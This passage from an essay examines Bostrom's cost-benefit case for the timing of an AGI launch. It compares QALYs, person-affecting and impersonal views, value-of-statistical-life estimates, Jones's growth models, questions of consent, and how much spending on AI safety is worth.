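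Surveys partly support Barnett. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* found that, when asked plainly, people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. More did once the researchers drew their attention to the long-term consequences. Many people may not think about future generations until someone mentions them, which is different from deciding that they do not matter.

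The worry about rounding errors is a good reason not to let huge numbers settle every question, but it does not show that future people should count for nothing. There are many positions between giving them full weight and giving them none, and Barnett's objection applies only to those near full weight.

### Counting the years of everyone who might live

Estimates of the life years that extinction would take away differ greatly depending on who is counted. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) counted only people alive at the time. He multiplied 7.6 billion people by an average of 32.5 remaining years to get 247 billion life years.

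*How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (RealClearScience, 2020) reports economist Jason Matheny's calculation that defence against asteroids would be worth $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity expected to die out within a generation. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) argues that preventing extinction has the value of all future human lives. On that basis, the Lifeboat Foundation reports, the cost came to about $2.50 per life year saved. For comparison, NICE will pay £25,000 or more for a QALY.

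In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) did the same for engineered pandemics. They put the loss from extinction at 10^16 life years, or ten billion people living for a million years, and assumed that $250 billion of spending would cut the risk by 1%. The cost per life year came to between 12 cents and $1,600, depending on how likely such a pandemic is. Using Lewis's 247 billion life years instead would multiply every cost by about 40,000, raising the range to between $5,000 and $65 million. Whether the spending looked like good value would then depend on how likely such a pandemic is.

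Even 10^16 may be far too low. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that Earth could stay habitable for some 500 million years. The number would be much larger if people spread to other stars. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that the local supercluster of galaxies has 10^13 stars and that each could support ten billion people, or 10^23 people at a time. On those assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

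Despite this apparent argument for haste, he concluded that people who want to maximize total welfare should almost always choose safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a decade's delay loses a tiny fraction of possible future welfare, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much expected welfare as ten million years of delay.

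Some economists dispute this way of ranking priorities. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, call it the "long-run argument" and examine it with standard population models. In some of these models, a smaller disaster also has permanent effects, because the people it kills would have had descendants. Saving lives today can then also benefit the distant future. However, this gives little support to a quick launch, since most people who would die during a pause are too old to have children.

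Counting everyone's welfare also changes how much good AGI would do by extending lives. If only total welfare matters, one life of 1,400 years is worth the same as twenty lives of seventy equally good years. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) makes the general point that, on such theories, the choice between longer lives and new people depends only on which produces more welfare. The extra centuries that dominate Bostrom's 2026 calculation could therefore add nothing if new people would otherwise have lived those years.

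### A quality weight for the whole future

Most of these calculations have no quality weights. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their result as a cost per QALY, but they count unadjusted life years in their table. Over millions of years, the average quality of life could matter as much as whether anyone is alive.

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat the expected value of the future as the product of two quantities they call surviving and flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids an early catastrophe. Flourishing is how good the future would be if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the best that could realistically happen.

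This product has the same form as Bostrom's expected value of a launch, which multiplies the chance of success by the worth of life afterwards. Flourishing takes the place of the quality weight, but it covers everyone who will ever live and everything that makes a civilization go well or badly. If the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing is 10%, raising flourishing to 12% would do as much good as raising the chance of survival to 96%. *Better Futures* argues that humanity is probably much further from the best possible future than from certain survival, so improving the future may deserve at least as much effort as raising the chance of survival.

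A scale of this kind avoids having to guess how many people will ever live. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* uses a similar one to compare AGI safety with preparing for the collapse of industry, measuring each by the percentage it adds to humanity's long-term value. The disadvantage is that nobody could survey what 10% of the best possible future would be like, so the scale is less concrete than a weight of 2 for life after AGI.

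In Bostrom's model, a higher quality weight for life after AGI usually makes the best launch date earlier. That effect almost vanishes if the whole future counts, because a few decades are a negligible part of it. Only the chance of survival then matters, unless the timing of the launch also changes how good the future will be. For instance, a hurried launch might leave a small group in permanent control, and so might a long pause, if enforcing it required a powerful body.

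An impersonal total could also include AIs, but only if they can feel. If conscious AIs replaced humanity and lived well, flourishing would continue after human extinction. Extinction would still be a disaster for the people who died, but the loss to the future might be much smaller than 10^16 life years.

### One choice, two answers

The person-affecting and impersonal views can disagree about when to launch AGI. In a simple example, a government can launch it now at a 10% risk of extinction, or in 40 years at a 1% risk. A successful launch gives everyone alive at the time 1,400 years of life at today's quality. A third of the people alive now would die during the wait. If humanity survives, future generations will live a total of 10^16 years.

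| | Launch now | Launch in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years for each person now alive | 1,260 | about 960 |
| Expected life years of future generations | 9.0 × 10^15 | 9.9 × 10^15 |

On the person-affecting view, the government should launch now, because each person would lose about 300 expected life years if it waited, or 2.4 trillion years across eight billion people. On the impersonal view, it should wait, because future generations would gain 900 trillion expected life years, about 375 times that loss.

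The case for waiting holds even if future people count for much less than people alive today. If each year of their lives counted for only 1% as much, the gain would still be almost four times the loss. The case also holds if humanity's future is much shorter than a million years. With equal weights, waiting is better as long as humanity would otherwise last more than about 3,300 years at its present size.

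Other dangers could make an early launch better on the impersonal view. If nuclear war, pandemics and other threats carried a combined extinction risk above about 0.24% a year, and a successful launch would end them, waiting forty years would be more dangerous for humanity than launching now. An early launch would also be better if it somehow made the whole future more than 10% better than a later one would.

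## What do QALYs leave out, and would another measure do better?

People alive today also want things that the quality weights for their own lives don't measure. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, wrote that people want, for example, to have their children live happy lives, to keep the world from ending, and to live in a world they understand. Total QALYs could rise even if none of these wishes came true.

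### Children, humanity and a world people understand

Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother who would gain from a quick launch may prefer to wait for her grandson's sake, but he may accept an earlier date for hers. On the assumptions used earlier, the best wait is three months for an 85-year-old and 14 years for a 25-year-old. If they cared about each other's QALYs as much as their own, both would choose 4.5 years, the wait that gives them the most QALYs in total. Caring about each other leads them to agree on a date, but it doesn't change the best date for the population. Bostrom allows a small exception for prioritarians, who give extra weight to what old people want. Old people mostly care about people younger than themselves, and this concern would move the date slightly later.

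This answers Kulveit's objection for children who are already alive, but not for the children people still hope to have. In a failed launch, a couple in their twenties who want a family would lose the chance to have one, yet the sum counts only the couple's own years.

Bostrom replied that AI could explain the world better and perhaps improve people's thinking. He added that most people already use devices and institutions they don't understand, and that even physicists lack a theory of quantum gravity. Few phone owners know how a phone works, but engineers do, and other people can question them or take them to court. If no human understood the systems that ran the world, people would have to rely on explanations from the systems they wanted to check.

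He gave his weakest answer on humanity's survival, which he said belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off. Another participant in the discussion argued that a view that respects people's life goals should count an existing person's strong wish for humanity to survive. A person-affecting view can count this wish without giving any weight to the interests of future people, because the wish belongs to people who exist now.

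Counting the value people place on humanity's survival could change the best date considerably. In the worked case with 3% discounting and a quality ratio of 2, each person can expect 18.2 discounted QALYs if AGI never arrives. If everyone also valued humanity's survival at 18.2 QALYs, the best wait would rise from 6.7 years to 9.2. At ten times that value, it would be 28 years.

Participants disagreed about how much people care about humanity. One pointed to falling birth rates and to politics, which is nearly all about people now living. This participant argued that concern for humanity would have to outweigh people's fear of getting Alzheimer's or losing their parents. Oliver Habryka thought the concern was strong, though not very coherent. Birth rates seem weak evidence to me, because someone can choose not to have children and still be horrified at the thought of nobody having any.

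### Should anyone have to agree first?

A QALY total also doesn't account for whether people consented to a risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first.

Giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says neither condition holds at present. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call this informed consent, because anything short of a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

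Bostrom expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the main question may be how people could nudge them. That may be realistic, but pressing for a vote is also a way to nudge them. Even if 60% of the world's people voted to launch, more than three billion others would still face a risk they had rejected or had no say in.

Häggström suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years, and guesses that the average person would find the question absurd. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI system separately, because at a 2% risk per release,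 humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

A Faust parameter is the answer to a standard gamble about the whole future, so it can reflect people's hopes for their children and for humanity, as well as their mistakes. Bostrom notes that what people say they want may differ from what is good for them, because they disagree about how dangerous AGI is, misjudge their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable. These are good reasons not to treat a Faust parameter as a measure of welfare, but much weaker reasons to ignore someone's refusal to take the gamble.

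### How many people want much longer lives?

Nearly all the gain in Bostrom's main case comes from extra centuries of life, which many people say they do not want. In *Living to 120 and Beyond*, a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, 56% said they would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, while 38% said they would. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. In a 2021 study, the psychologists Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked Americans about a treatment that would let them live indefinitely. 33% said they would use it, 42% said they would not, and the rest were unsure.

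Answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, and Pew did not promise that the extra decades would be healthy. In a 2016 survey by Yotam Donner and colleagues, most Americans wanted to live to 120 or longer if they could be sure of good mental and physical health. That supports Bostrom's view that people who turn down a longer life are often picturing a longer old age. But people who want to live to 120 may not want to live to 1,400.

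Averages hide this disagreement. Suppose 38% of people would live for 1,400 years after a launch and everyone else would decline the treatment and live for another 40. Average life expectancy would be 557 years, and the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 93%. Most people would be risking their lives for a treatment they did not intend to use. They could still gain from a better quality of life, so whether the risk was worthwhile for them would depend on the quality weight.

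### Does a health weight measure welfare?

The philosophers John Broome and Daniel Hausman deny that the weights in a QALY measure how well people's lives go. Broome argues that the harm an illness does depends on the rest of a person's life. A stiff finger can end a violinist's career but barely affect a translator, and a wheelchair user loses much more in a town full of steps than in one with ramps. If so, no single number can represent how much a health condition harms each person who has it, and Broome concludes that analysts have to measure wellbeing as a whole.

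In *Valuing Health* (2015), Hausman adds that people's health does not determine how well their lives go. He also distrusts the surveys because respondents may have thought about a condition for only a few minutes before valuing it. But he does not want governments to measure wellbeing instead. He thinks a liberal state should value health by how much illness limits what people can do and makes them suffer, and let citizens judge for themselves what makes a life good.

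Bostrom's weights avoid part of Broome's objection because they cover everything that makes life good, but the objection still applies when anyone tries to estimate them. Good health may be worth more to people who also have money and free time, and less to people who have lost their sense of purpose, so an analyst cannot safely estimate the gains from health, wealth and leisure separately and add them up. On Hausman's view that governments should protect what people are able to do, a comfortable future in which people had lost control would count as a serious loss, however satisfied they felt.

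### Do QALYs undervalue disabled people?

Suppose a drug gives two patients ten more years of life. One is in full health apart from the disease, and the other also has a permanent disability that gives each year a quality weight of 0.7. Saving the first produces 10 QALYs and saving the second only 7. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because people who already live with a disability also get lower priority for life-saving treatment when QALYs are used to allocate it.

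American law restricts QALYs for this reason. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, partly because its rankings drew on survey judgements about life with a disability. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, which covers older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials negotiating Medicare drug prices may not use evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable. A 2024 federal rule forbids health programmes that receive federal money to deny or limit care using any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. Researchers can still calculate QALYs, and none of these rules covers decisions about AGI.

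Bostrom's calculation gives everyone the same average weight, so a disabled person's death counts as much as anyone else's. If an analyst gave each person an individual weight, disabled people's deaths could again count for less. Someone with a hard life may have more reason to gamble on a better one, but that doesn't mean the rest of us should mind less if the gamble kills them.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses drug prices, reports an alternative called equal value of life years gained alongside QALYs. It gives every added year of life the same weight, close to the average for the general public, whatever the patient's health. It counts improvements in quality of life only during the years the patient would have lived anyway.

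This method would barely change the choice between launching now and never launching if people lived 1,400 years. If life after AGI were twice as good, the first 40 years would count double and the other 1,360 would count once, for a total of 1,440. The break-even risk would then be 97.2% instead of 98.6%. With a life expectancy of 60 years, it would fall from 66.7% to 60%.

But the method fails if survivors could live in misery. At a weight of −20, their first 40 years would count as −800 QALYs, while the next 1,360 years, though just as miserable, would count as +1,360. The total of 560 is far more than the 40 QALYs people have now, so the method would rate a launch that was certain to lead to lasting torture as an improvement.

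### What do people pay to avoid dying?

Government economists often measure the benefit of saving lives in money. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain that researchers estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by observing their behavior, such as how much they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

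Shulman and Thornley apply this to a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still more than the programme would cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

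In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley repeat the calculation at $100,000 per QALY and get $412 billion, which only just exceeds the cost. That figure counts life years without adjusting for quality. With an average quality weight of about 0.85, the benefit would be about $350 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit five times as large on either measure.

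The programme has a wider margin under the value of a statistical life, which implies a higher price for each year. If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. The value of a statistical life can also reflect how people die. British and American officials have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics should also get a higher value. The method also doesn't need a weight for full health or a neutral point.

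Measuring welfare by what people will pay for safety counts a poor person for less than a rich one, even if both value their lives equally, because the poor person cannot pay as much. A QALY counts the same for either of them. Governments reduce this problem by using one value per life for all their citizens, but a world total would need the same value for Americans and Nigerians.

The method also works only for small risks. A value of $10 million per life implies that someone would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than many people could afford, and $5 million to avoid a 50% chance. We cannot infer from wages for dangerous jobs what risk people would take for a much longer life. Those wages also reflect how much workers fear their own deaths when everyone else would still be alive to look after their families, so they don't measure how much workers would pay to prevent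 everyone from dying.

### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to work out how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. In the model that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, a person's utility in a given year depends on their consumption c, and being dead counts as 0. The formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or ū + log c when γ is 1. Here γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value, whereas in Bostrom's paper the same letter describes extra years of life. The constant ū makes being alive worth something in itself.

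Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year, or about $250,000 compared with $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, today's utility is 6. With a γ of 2, ū is 7, and a year's utility can't rise above that, so greater wealth could make a year at most 17% better than it is now. With a γ of 3, the limit is 8%. Logarithmic utility has no limit, but making a year twice as good would take a 400-fold rise in consumption.

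The choice is between launching AI and never launching it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, but there is a one-time risk that everyone dies. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9% with a γ of 2 and 1.9% with a γ of 3. If AI made people infinitely rich at once, the last two figures would rise only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

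Jones (2025) sums up these results in a talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, as a 33% risk with logarithmic utility and "2% or less" with a γ of 2 or 3. The "2% or less" is accurate only for a γ of 3. The 33% comes from a simpler model in which society chooses how long to run an AI that adds 10% to growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings the total risk of extinction to a third. Nobody knows the yearly risk, but if it is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice is never to start.

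If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29.0% with a γ of 2 and 26.5% with a γ of 3. Each extra year of life brings a full year's utility, while extra dollars bring less and less as people get richer. Most of the increase can be calculated from the yearly rates. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1%, and adding the 1% death rate gives 2%, so one unit of utility a year is worth 1/0.02, or 50 units. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5% and raises the value to 66.7 units. The break-even risk from longer life alone is therefore 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%.

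This is Bostrom's launch-or-never rule with discounting. With Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% a year before AGI and 1 in 1,400 a year afterwards, longer life alone would justify a risk of 69%. Jones's figures for acceptable risk are much lower, mainly because he assumes a far smaller gain in lifespan.

Jones's model has a serious weakness as a measure for the whole world. With a γ of 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With a γ of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Taken literally, the formula implies that billions of people would be better off dead, which they do not believe. Jones has average Americans in mind, and he notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble because extra consumption is worth more to them.

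Jones's model also leaves out more than Bostrom's does. Its only sources of welfare are consumption and being alive, so friendship, freedom and health count only if they raise consumption or prevent death. Its advantage is that Jones has to derive how much life improves from how much people consume and how much they will pay to stay alive, whereas Bostrom assumes the improvement.

### How much is safety worth?

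In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) also considers the case where AI is coming anyway. The paper begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

His main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending could remove half of that risk. Even spending an entire year's GDP on safety would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade. That figure gives no weight to future generations. If they counted as one extra population the size of today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, it would rise to 29.5%.

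Jones ran the model ten million times with different values to see how much the result depends on his guesses. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

The most important assumption is how much safety a dollar buys, which nobody knows. Spending 1% of GDP or more might also be far more than the field could use, since it would need many more trained researchers than exist. In his talk, Jones makes a more modest claim, that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. This is easier to accept because it holds even if he has greatly overestimated what money can achieve.

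### Where the measures agree

The table compares how much extinction risk QALYs and Jones's model would justify, using his discount and death rates for both. In the QALY rows, the quality ratio compares life with and without AI.

| Measure | Life gets richer or better, but no longer | Death rate also halves |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs, life no better | 0% | 25% |
| QALYs, life twice as good | 50% | 62.5% |
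| Jones, nearly logarithmic utility | 35% | 57% |
| Jones, γ of 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| Jones, γ of 3 | 1.9% | 27% |

Every value in the last column is at least 25%, so by each measure longer lives could justify a large risk. The measures give different values for a better life. In QALY terms, Jones's figures for growth alone correspond to quality ratios of 1.54, 1.05 and 1.02, all below the ratio of 2 that Bostrom calls a "small" difference. If γ is 2 or 3, the ratio could reach 2 only if AI improved life in ways that money cannot buy.

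Safety is also worth paying for under each of these measures, and Bostrom's assumptions strengthen that case. Removing one percentage point of risk would save 0.4 years per person if a failed launch took away only the forty years people have left, but 14 years if a successful launch would give them 1,400. Someone who expects AGI to bring lives that long, and does not discount the later years, should therefore be willing to pay 35 times as much for the same gain in safety.
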